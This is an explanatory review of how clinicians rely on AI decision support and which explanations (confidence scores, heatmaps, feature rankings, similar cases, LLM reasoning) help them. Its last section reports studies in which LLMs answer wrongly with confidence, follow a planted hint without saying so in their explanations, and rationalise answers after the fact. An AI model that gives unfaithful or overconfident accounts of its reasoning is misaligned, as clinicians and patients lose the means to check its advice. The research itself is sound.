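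Experiments have found the same trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that only listed influential features, and a lower RSR than no explanation. The size of both effects is very uncertain. The increase in RAIR could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 33%, and the decrease in RSR from almost nothing to about 25%.

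*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two kinds of loss that accuracy combines: the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely overall, and the loss from failing to tell in which cases to follow it. The two have different remedies. In the example, the AI is right in 44 of the 68 cases where only the AI or only the clinician is right. Clinicians who cannot tell which cases those are would do best to follow the AI every time, which would give them 160 correct cases. To get more than 160 right, they would have to recognise some of the AI's errors.

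### Clinician and AI against the AI alone

In the example, clinicians working alone get 140 cases right, so both designs help them. Both still fall short of the AI alone, which gets 160 right, and well short of the best possible combination, which gets 184. In that combination, clinicians end up right whenever either they or the AI were right at first.

Schemmer and colleagues give a condition for beating the AI, on the same assumptions as the table. If *IA* is the number of cases where only the clinician was first right and *CA* the number where only the AI was, clinicians with the AI do better than the AI alone when

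RSR × *IA* > (1 − RAIR) × *CA*.

The left side counts the AI errors that clinicians prevent, and the right side counts the cases where they reject correct advice. With the bare prediction, clinicians prevent 18 errors and reject correct advice in 22 cases. With the persuasive explanation, they prevent 6 errors and reject correct advice in 11 cases. If RSR is 75%, clinicians would have to accept the AI's correct advice in at least 27 of the 44 cases for the left side to be larger.

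Real teams usually fail this test too. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis across many fields, found that people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by about a third of a standard deviation. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed 8,723 readings in six clinical settings. In every setting, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it but worse than the model alone, although the shortfall for melanoma was small enough to be chance. With *RareLens* (2026), a tool for rare diseases, the full success rate was 21.3% for the tool alone, 10.0% for physicians using it and 0.8% for physicians without it.

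These studies don't show that clinicians should leave these decisions to software. They compare people and software on tasks that researchers chose because both could attempt them with the same information, whereas in live care a clinician can examine the patient. There is also evidence that clinicians and software could work better together. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians with an LLM scored below the best LLMs alone, but they often left out good recommendations the model had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model.

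Small studies can also show a team beating the AI by luck. *AI Reliance & Decision Quality* gives an example in which seven of the AI's ten recommendations are right and a person follows seven at random. That person has an 18.3% chance of scoring higher than the AI. When the AI is very accurate, clinicians can override only a few of its answers without doing worse than it does. If it is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, anyone who follows fewer than 80% of its answers will do worse than the AI.

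### When some errors do more harm than others

A missed cancer is usually worse than a needless biopsy, but the analysis so far has counted all wrong answers equally. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) includes a diagnosis case study that weights a missed disease three times as heavily as a false alarm. With that weighting, the 200 cases give opposite answers depending on which mistakes the AI and the clinicians tend to make.

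| Typical mistakes | Bare prediction | Persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The AI misses cancers, clinicians order needless biopsies | 6 missed cancers, 22 needless biopsies: harm 40 | 18 missed cancers, 11 needless biopsies: harm 65 |
| The AI prompts needless biopsies, clinicians miss cancers | 22 missed cancers, 6 needless biopsies: harm 72 | 11 missed cancers, 18 needless biopsies: harm 51 |

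The table leaves out the 16 cases that both the clinicians and the AI get wrong, because they add the same harm to both designs. The bare prediction is clearly better when the AI misses cancers, and the persuasive explanation is better when clinicians miss them, even though it leads clinicians to abandon three times as many right answers. In practice, clinicians and the AI will each make both kinds of mistake, so a study has to report how many of each kind remain in the final decisions.

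Schoeffer and colleagues suggest another way to weight errors, the Fβ-score, which can penalise following wrong advice more heavily than rejecting correct advice. The score is useful if over-reliance is the main worry, but it does not measure harm to patients. A clinician can miss a cancer by accepting an incorrect "benign" result or by rejecting a correct "malignant" one, and the patient is equally badly off.

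### Limits of the design

Recording a first answer may commit people to it and make them less willing to switch, which would lower RAIR and raise RSR. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the low RAIR in their experiment. In an experiment on classifying everyday images that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, people who answered first followed the AI less, and were less accurate, than people who saw its answer straight away. People also sometimes correct themselves on a second look, so some changes of answer may have nothing to do with the AI. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these changes from those caused by the advice. Adding a group that judged every case twice without advice would help to separate them.

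Many tools also give their advice before the clinician has decided. A doctor who opens a prepared antibiotic order has no first answer to compare with her final one. Researchers can still compare her with doctors who work without the tool, as Lyell and colleagues did with drug alerts, or use a statistical model to estimate what she would have answered alone. Both methods can show how advice changes decisions on average, but not whether a particular doctor abandoned a right answer. RAIR and RSR also require answers that are either right or wrong, so a study of gestational age, where an estimate can be off by a few days, needs its own definition of reliance.

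Researchers often make AI errors more common than in practice so that they have enough to study. The AI in the hotel experiment was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. This can change which design looks better. Suppose that in the worked example the AI had been right in 12 of the 24 cases that only the clinician got right. If clinicians behaved as before, the bare prediction would lead to 159 right answers and the persuasive explanation to 164. Researchers can correct for this by applying the measured RAIR and RSR to a realistic mix of cases, as here, but only if people respond to advice the same way when errors are rare, and they may well check less.

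Most of these experiments also provide little direct evidence about clinicians. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Even when the participants are doctors, a written case involves no risk of harming a patient, no family to answer to and no other patients waiting.

Live studies need other measures. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert, the software's most serious warning, still in place. It also tracked how often the software's first check came up red, and found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared, which a single-session experiment could not have shown. Under the end-of-visit measure, clearing a red alert counts as a success even if the alert was wrong, although the study found that the software's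 severity ratings corresponded to clinicians' own.

### Looking beyond reliance

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that the whole approach is too narrow. They group trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's task under the acronym TRAP, and object that all four measures reduce the clinician's role to accepting or rejecting an answer. Clinicians can also follow part of a recommendation or take an idea from it. An experiment may also give the AI a role it would not have on a ward, where its advice might arrive after the doctor has entered an order. The AI's task is often only a small part of the clinician's job, so a wrong diagnosis that "misleads" a participant might in practice lead to a test that reveals the error. Tools can also be useful in unplanned ways, such as when a doctor uses an explanation to justify a decision to a colleague.

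The paper proposes that researchers first decide which behaviour matters and then build the most realistic study they can to measure it. Radiologists could write a diagnosis in free text, as they would for a real patient, instead of accepting or rejecting one. Studies could measure later tasks and the clinician's end goals, or simulate conversations with patients and colleagues. The paper recommends involving clinicians throughout development and letting them explore working models early. It also warns against assuming that results for an alert apply to an assistant. It does not call for abandoning reliance measures.

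The argument is persuasive about what accept-or-reject scores leave out. It is less persuasive about whether these omissions make tools look worse than they are, because a wrong diagnosis can also lead to a needless test. Evaluations that use free-text answers would still need to include wrong advice.

A later experiment supports the point about partial reliance. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure in difficult written cases. Some saw one recommended treatment, some saw options to consider and some saw options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice, which gave a baseline without anyone answering the same case twice. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

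Physicians who saw a recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, although the recommendations were optimal only 31.8% of the time. When the advice was poor, many chose a treatment one step away from it, such as a slightly different amount of fluid. These adjusted plans were optimal far more often than plans that departed further from the advice, but a score that recorded only acceptance or rejection would have counted the adjusted plans as rejections. However, physicians also chose the exact recommended treatment more often than they would have unaided, and about equally so whether it was good or poor.

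Physicians did not make significantly better decisions with any form of advice than they did unaided (47.1%), so the study does not show that the tool helps. It does complicate the case for less directive advice. In the crisis-hotline experiment by Adam and colleagues, flags protected clinicians from a biased model better than recommendations did, but in this study, physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw only options to avoid (42.9%).

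## Confidence scores, heatmaps and similar cases

An 82-year-old man comes to hospital short of breath, and software classifies his chest X-ray as pneumonia. He actually has heart failure, which can also make the lungs look cloudy on an X-ray, and he needs drugs to clear fluid from his lungs, not antibiotics. His doctor might see one of five common explanations alongside the label: a confidence score, a heatmap, a ranking of the patient features that most influenced the prediction, a few similar past cases, or the model's record on patients like him. Each lets her check something different, so whether she catches the mistake depends partly on which one she sees.

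### Confidence scores

A confidence score usually comes from the same calculation as the prediction. A neural network ends with one raw number for each possible answer (*z*₁, *z*₂ and so on), and a formula called softmax converts these numbers into shares of 100%:

share for answer *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) ÷ (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + …)

For example, raw numbers of 2 for pneumonia and 0 for heart failure become 88% and 12%. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, averages its trees' probabilities instead.

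The shares add up to 100% even when the right answer is not among the options. If the man had a blood clot in his lung and the network had learned only pneumonia and heart failure, it would still divide 100% between those two.

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that 90% of the predictions with a score of 90% are correct. Developers test this by grouping past predictions by score and counting the correct ones in each group. Two tools can give identical answers on the same 200 X-rays even if only one has calibrated scores.

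| X-rays | Correct predictions | Score on the calibrated tool | Score on the uncalibrated tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clear ones | 90 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 difficult ones | 60 | 60% | 90% |

A doctor who is right 75% of the time on both kinds of X-ray follows the software whenever its score is above 75%. With the calibrated tool, she follows it on the clear X-rays and makes up her own mind on the difficult ones, so she can expect 90 + 75 = 165 right answers. With the uncalibrated tool, she follows every prediction and gets 150, the same as she would without software. The developer could fix this without changing any predictions, by checking how often predictions with each score had been right and displaying that percentage instead.

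A calibrated score is not necessarily useful. A tool that displayed 75% on all 200 X-rays would be calibrated, since 150 of its answers are right, but it would not help the doctor decide which answers to doubt. A calibrated score can also be wrong for a particular kind of patient. If 20 of the clear X-rays came from a portable machine and the model got only 12 of those right, a score of 90% would be accurate for the clear X-rays overall but far too high for the portable ones. Even where a 90% score is accurate, one in ten predictions is wrong, and the doctor cannot tell which from the score.

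LLMs can also write a confidence rating as part of their answer. This rating is produced differently from a softmax score, but it too can be badly calibrated. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test in which 16 models diagnosed 200 radiology cases and rated their confidence from 0 to 4, with the option to answer "I don't know". Confident mistakes lost points. The best model scored 758 out of 2,000 and a panel of radiologists scored 988.7, although the most accurate models nearly matched the radiologists on the number of correct diagnoses. Several models would have scored much higher if they had answered "I don't know" more often.

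Clinicians do seem to change their behaviour in response to the score. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify stored breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians read ten images in each of five conditions:

- alone
- with the AI's label
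- with a probability for each class as well
- with the suspected tumour's location added
- with areas of high and low confidence marked within that location

The AI had been right 81% of the time in testing. Adding more explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) appears to analyse the same experiment. It found that high confidence scores raised trust substantially but led to over-reliance and lower accuracy. When scores were low, clinicians agreed with the AI less and took longer.

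The study's design makes it hard to say how much of this was due to the explanations. All the clinicians saw the conditions in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have hidden a benefit or created the appearance of one. Agreeing with the AI also took less work, because clinicians had to enter their own diagnosis only if they rated their agreement below 3 out of 5. Still, they slowed down when the score was low, as a calibrated score should encourage them to do. The simple confidence flags tested by Levy and colleagues achieved less.

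### How a heatmap can mislead

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues write in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that the most common heatmaps in medical imaging show saliency. The software calculates how much the model's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then colours the pixels with the largest effect. A related method, Grad-CAM, works on a later layer of the network, which holds many small grids that each respond to a different pattern. It weights each grid by its average influence on the predicted diagnosis, adds the grids together, keeps the positive values and stretches the result over the image. The grids may be as coarse as 7 squares by 7, which is why the coloured patches have blurred edges.

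A doctor can use a heatmap to check whether the model used a sensible part of the image. If the heatmap highlights a hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray, she has good reason to ignore the prediction.

But a heatmap shows only where the influential pixels are, not how the model used them. Pneumonia and heart failure can both cloud the lower lungs. A model that wrongly predicts pneumonia for the 82-year-old may rely on the same cloudy area as a model that correctly predicts heart failure, so the two heatmaps could look almost identical. The doctor sees the abnormal tissue highlighted, which may reassure her about the wrong label. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports a similar limit from interviews with radiologists about software that judges how far a cancer has spread. One kind of explanation let them verify individual lesions but not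 how the software had used those lesions to determine a stage.

A heatmap may also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match what produced the model's output. Saliency measures only the effect of small changes, which can differ from what the prediction depends on. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia whenever at least one lung is cloudy, and a patient has two cloudy lungs. Making one lung slightly clearer wouldn't change the prediction, because the other is still cloudy, so a saliency map could leave both lungs blank even though the prediction depends entirely on them.

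Nicolson and colleagues cite research showing that many saliency methods produce heatmaps that do not depend on the underlying model. One test replaces the numbers the network learned in training with random ones. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot have shown what the network had learned. Some methods mostly highlight edges and contrast, and since tumours often have sharp edges, these methods may mark them whatever the model does. A doctor cannot detect this by looking at the heatmap, because an unfaithful heatmap may look as plausible as a faithful one.

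### Experiments with marked images

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), a randomised trial published in *JAMA*, tested whether heatmaps help clinicians recognise a biased model. The 457 participants were US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read case descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease were. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The heatmaps for these predictions marked areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have noticed that something was wrong.

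Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. Predictions changed their accuracy as follows.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased model, and even that gain could be due to chance. The result is discouraging because the researchers had chosen a fault that heatmaps could reveal. A heatmap is less likely to help with the 82-year-old if it highlights his cloudy lungs.

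Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* describes a 2024 study in *Radiology* that compared two forms of explanation. In the study, 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, read chest X-rays with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Local explanations pointed to an area of the image. Global explanations described the AI's reasoning in more general terms and used similar images from earlier examinations. When the suggestions were correct, physicians were 92.8% accurate with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. Accuracy fell significantly with both when the suggestions were wrong.

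Physicians who saw local explanations were more likely to accept a suggestion and tended to accept it faster. Greater acceptance alone would raise accuracy on correct suggestions, so the 7.5-point advantage may not mean that the explanations helped physicians judge the advice.

Heatmaps sometimes add little to a prediction that is already helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

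Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, found a much larger benefit. Six breast radiologists read 200 stored mammograms three times, at least a month apart: alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The researchers moved 30% of the AI's recommendations one category up or down the scale radiologists use to grade suspicion of cancer, without telling the radiologists.

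According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists who saw the altered advice before deciding followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. When they saw it only after deciding, they wrongly revised their answer in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. When the advice was unaltered, their accuracy was 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% alone, so they don't seem to have simply become more sceptical of everything.

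Explanations should have this kind of effect, but the researchers created the errors by changing the recommendation after the model had produced it, which may have made them easier to catch. If the heatmap still came from the model's original output, a radiologist might have seen a "suspicious" label on a mammogram with nothing suspicious marked, and the mismatch would have revealed the error. When a model makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same mistaken calculation and may fit the wrong label well. The radiologists also did the readings with heatmaps last, after they had already seen each mammogram twice. The experiment needs to be repeated with a model's natural errors and more than six readers.

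There is also good evidence that marks on an image help clinicians accept correct advice. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) reported on a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health*. It appears to be the same trial that *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) described. Fifty radiologists and 75 less specialised clinicians and trainees looked for bleeding in 50 stored head CT scans. Each read every scan in three separate sessions, one without AI, one with the AI's answer, and one with both the answer and annotations on the scan. The AI was right on 80% of scans.

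Compared with no AI, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 (uncertainty range 1.49 to 2.28). This figure combines the benefit of the annotations with the benefit of being given the right answer. However, Gaube and colleagues report that annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. They also found that under-reliance did more damage than over-reliance. With an AI that is right on 40 scans out of 50, clinicians have four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice, so the balance could be different for a less accurate tool.

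The benefit makes sense because a small bleed is easy to overlook but often easy to confirm once an annotation marks it. In the case of the man with cloudy lungs, the doctor already knows where to look, and the difficult part is deciding what the cloudiness means.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* also found that annotations helped physicians who were not radiologists. But all the AI advice was correct, so the experiment could not show whether annotations would make wrong advice more persuasive.

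### Ranked patient features

Many risk scores come from a table of facts about the patient instead of an image. To explain one, software often uses a method called SHAP, which takes the difference between the patient's score and the average score and assigns a share of it to each fact. Suppose the average patient has a 10% risk of needing intensive care. For one patient, the model estimates a risk of 20% from her low oxygen alone, 14% from her age alone, and 32% from both. Low oxygen adds 10 points if it is counted before age and 18 if it is counted after, an average of 14. Age adds 4 points if it is counted first and 12 if it is counted second, an average of 8. The two averages add up to 22 points, the full difference between 10% and 32%. With more facts, the software averages over all the possible orders or estimates that average.

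A clinician can use the ranking to check the inputs. She might notice that the most influential laboratory value is three days old or was typed incorrectly. She might also see that the model relies on something it shouldn't. The bias in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment might have been easier to spot if, instead of a heatmap, clinicians had seen age at the top of a list of reasons for predicting pneumonia.

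The ranking describes how the model uses the facts, and a clinician may mistake this for how the disease works. A model might raise its estimate of a patient's risk because she has had many blood tests, when the tests are only a sign that her doctors were already worried. The ranking also leaves out anything the model never received.

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) studied CORONET, a tool that recommends whether to admit patients who have both cancer and COVID-19 but considers only how severe the COVID-19 is likely to be. Twenty-three health professionals decided on ten invented cases. They saw a recommendation and a score from 0 to 3 for every case, and for the last five they also saw ranked features and a plot of the tool's past predictions.

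In each half, the tool wrongly recommended sending home one patient who needed admission because of complications from cancer treatment. Fifteen of the 23 participants followed the wrong recommendation when it came without an explanation, and 11 did when it came with one. The improvement is hard to interpret because the two cases involved different patients. The more informative result may be that nearly half still sent the patient home when given an explanation. A faithful ranking could not have listed a danger the tool did not consider, so the participants had to notice what was missing. Thirteen of the 23 reported no change in how well they understood why the tool made wrong recommendations, and 17% reported understanding it less.

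The experiment also produced the finding that explanations make clinicians reflect longer when they disagree with a model. The median decision times were as follows.

| Clinician's decision | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tool | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Disagreed with the tool | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

The increase from 61 to 84 seconds was not statistically significant, so the evidence for longer reflection is weak. The drop from 48 to 38 seconds was significant, and Wysocki and colleagues warn that explanations may make people quicker to confirm what they already think. Practice may also explain the drop, since the cases with explanations always came second. But practice should have shortened the time for disagreements too, and it did not, so longer reflection is worth testing in a larger study. That study would also need to check whether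 clinicians used the extra time to reach better decisions.

### Similar past cases

To find similar cases, a neural network converts each image into a long list of numbers. Software compares the new image's list with those of archived images, typically by adding up the squared differences between corresponding numbers, and displays the images with the smallest totals. If the archive includes confirmed diagnoses, the doctor can see those too. If the five closest matches to the 82-year-old's X-ray came from three patients with pneumonia and two with heart failure, the doctor would have a good reason to consider both conditions, which a heatmap might not give her.

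The doctor can also judge the matches herself, since comparing images is part of her training. But a network may treat two X-rays as similar because the patients are the same size or because the same machine took both. A rare disease may not be in the archive. Designers can also make the display misleading by retrieving only cases that share the predicted diagnosis. The doctor would then see five convincing examples of pneumonia and not learn that the next closest match had heart failure.

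Whether the similar cases reflect how the model made its prediction depends on its design. In some tools, software searches for similar images after a separate calculation has produced the prediction, and those images may have played no part in it. Nicolson and colleagues instead used a part-prototype model to estimate how far along a pregnancy is. The model makes its prediction by comparing parts of a new ultrasound image of the fetus with parts of training images. Its explanation is that the fetus looks like one in the training images at, for example, 30 weeks, and heatmaps mark the parts that match.

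Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated gestational age from 65 stored images in each of three stages. They worked alone, then with the model's estimates, then with its estimates and explanations.

| | Alone | With estimates | With estimates and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

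The estimates helped a great deal. The explanations did not significantly change error or agreement, though they made participants slightly more confident. Trust did not rise and may have fallen. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by following it more closely.

Participants varied widely around the averages. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to be those whose estimates improved, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would fall into this group. A hospital therefore could not have known in advance who should see the explanations.

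Because RAIR and RSR do not suit estimates, Nicolson and colleagues used their own measure of reliance. They counted reliance as appropriate when participants relied on a model estimate that was better than their own, or did not rely on one that was worse. Reliance was appropriate 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally measure the fetus and do not estimate its age by eye. Participants may therefore have deferred to the model more than they would in their usual work.

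### The model's record on cases like this one

A developer can divide past cases into groups and report how often the model was right in each, instead of giving one overall accuracy figure. The doctor treating the 82-year-old might learn that the model is right 90% of the time overall but only 60% of the time for patients over 80 with heart disease. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users this kind of subgroup information, along with common patterns and potential failures. The plot in CORONET is a visual version. Each dot is a past patient, positioned by the tool's score and coloured by outcome, so a clinician can see that some patients with low scores died.

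This form of explanation has an advantage over heatmaps and feature rankings because it requires only past predictions and the correct answers, not an understanding of why the model gave its answer. It can show that a model works badly for a group of patients even if nobody knows why.

Someone still has to decide which cases count as similar. The man is over 80, has heart disease and was X-rayed on a portable machine, and the model's accuracy may differ for each of these patient groups. Narrower groups are more relevant but contain fewer cases. If the model was right for 800 of 1,000 past patients, its true accuracy is probably between 77% and 82%. If it was right for 8 of 10, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A display that showed only "80%" would hide this difference.

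Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Confidence Scores* that clinical tools should include this kind of record. They base this on a study of 272 people, who were not clinicians, in which describing an AI's performance on similar past cases improved decisions but stating its overall accuracy did not. The study appears to be the one in *Beyond Predictions*, for which Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) recruited 272 US adults online and asked them to predict whether people in a census survey earned more than $80,000 a year.

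Behzad and colleagues built the record by training a second model to predict when the main model would be right or wrong. The second model was a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions. Each end point of the tree defined a group of similar people, and participants saw how often the main model had been right for that group. The tree was only 66% accurate at predicting the main model's mistakes. Each participant made 40 predictions that counted, and the main model was right on 32 of those cases.

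| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The AI's answer, after learning that it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The AI's answer and its confidence | 82.5% |
| The AI's answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. This supports Gurney and colleagues' view that overall accuracy is not enough. But people shown confidence scores, which are much easier to produce, did at least as well as those shown the record on similar cases.

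The experiment gives little support for Gurney and colleagues' further claim that the record was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the AI's confidence and its accuracy for similar people were either both above 80% or both below it. Both figures were misleadingly high for four of the AI's eight errors. In those cases, participants who saw either figure followed the wrong answer more often than those who saw only the AI's answer. Participants who saw the record followed it slightly less often than those who saw confidence scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the figures were low, both groups followed the AI's errors less often.

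Participants thus followed the figure they saw, whether or not it was a good guide to the case. They learned the right answer after every prediction, which would have helped them judge how much to trust the AI, whereas doctors get such feedback late, if at all.

Clinicians may also trust a tool less after seeing its performance. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, health professionals rated their trust in a tool that displayed its performance at 4.65 on average, compared with 4.95 for a standard strep throat checklist. Lower trust would be useful if it helped them catch the tool's errors, but the experiment could not test this because all the advice was correct.

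A model's record on similar cases would be most useful when its confidence score is misleadingly high, such as when it has often been wrong about X-rays from a portable machine but still gives them high scores. The cases Behzad and colleagues chose did not include this situation. Testing whether the record helps would require clinicians, and cases in which the confidence score and the record conflict.

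## Written reasoning and cited sources from language models

An assistant built on an LLM can give its explanation in sentences. For the 82-year-old with heart failure, it might write that cloudy lower lungs and shortness of breath point to pneumonia, and cite a guideline on treating pneumonia. This gives his doctor specific claims to check. She may notice that the paragraph leaves out his swollen ankles, or that the guideline covers treatment and gives no reason to think he has pneumonia. But a paragraph supporting the wrong diagnosis can be as fluent as one supporting the right diagnosis, and every statement in it can be true.

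### How an LLM produces reasons

An LLM writes its answer one piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text so far. If it writes out findings and inferences before giving a diagnosis such as "pneumonia", they can affect the diagnosis. Reasons it writes after the diagnosis cannot have contributed to it. Developers often prompt for a step-by-step explanation before the answer because this tends to make the answer more accurate.

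Even then, the steps may have had little effect on the answer. Something else in the question may have made one diagnosis very likely from the start, and the model may have produced steps to fit it. The explanation would then be unfaithful, in the same sense as a heatmap that does not match what produced the output. Faithfulness is different from correctness. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer.

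### Testing whether stated reasons are faithful

Researchers cannot read a model's reasons directly from its millions of numbers, so they change the question and see whether the answer changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and, for each reason, quoted the words in the question it relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

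The other 90% of the reasons may still have mattered. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a cloudy patch on the X-ray. If any two of these are enough for the diagnosis, removing one would change nothing, even if the model had used all three. Saliency maps have the same weakness when both lungs are cloudy. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower limit on how much the steps matter.

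Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models and 150 questions. In one question, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o mini cited all three in its answer. Removing the small jaw and cleft palate from the question left the answer unchanged, but removing the heart defect changed it. Across all the models, 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed.

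That figure may be too high as well as too low. When the researchers asked each model the same question ten times, its answers agreed only 73% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. So some answers would have changed regardless of what the researchers removed. This could also explain the paper's most surprising result, that cited concepts mattered more often when the answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many right answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. A simpler possible explanation is that models' answers are less consistent on hard questions, so any change to the wording is more likely to change the answer.

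The models also cited different reasons from one attempt to the next. Pairs of models that gave the same answer 81% of the time shared only about 9% of their cited concepts. When two models give a doctor the same diagnosis, they may therefore have relied on different evidence.

A second test by Afolabi and colleagues gives stronger evidence that explanations can be unfaithful by leaving out what decided the answer. They added a hint to each question, naming a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, although they had answered most of the questions correctly without the hint. Explanations from GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's mentioned it about half the time.

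On a ward, the hint could be a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter or a doctor's typed question, such as "Could this be pneumonia?" The model might agree and give three clinical reasons, and the doctor might mistake its answer for an independent second opinion. The researchers tested only blunt hints in exam questions, so it is unclear how often subtler hints have this effect.

A model's stated reasons can support a diagnosis even if they are unfaithful, meaning that they don't reflect how the model reached it. If the patient has the findings and the findings support the diagnosis, the argument is sound. But a clinician can't use an unfaithful explanation to find out what influenced the model's answer or to predict when the model will go wrong. It is safer to read the text as a case for the diagnosis, which she can check against the patient, than as an account of how the model reached it.

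### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether such a case helps clinicians. In the study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and typed their answers as free text. The researchers randomly assigned 24 of them to work without AI and the rest to see one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

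| Output | Radiologists | Output correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (uncertainty range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses, with short reasons | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step explanation | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

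Radiologists given step-by-step explanations were 7.2 points more accurate than those given only a diagnosis. The two conditions were not fully distinct, because the diagnosis-only outputs sometimes included a brief reason or a paraphrase of the case. Those outputs averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step explanations.

A bigger difficulty is that asking GPT-4 for a different format also changed its diagnoses. For a 59-year-old woman with a tumour in a blind eye and masses in her liver, the step-by-step output correctly identified a melanoma that had started in the eye and spread. The list put another type of cancer first and did not include melanoma. Radiologists in the two groups therefore saw different advice as well as different explanations.

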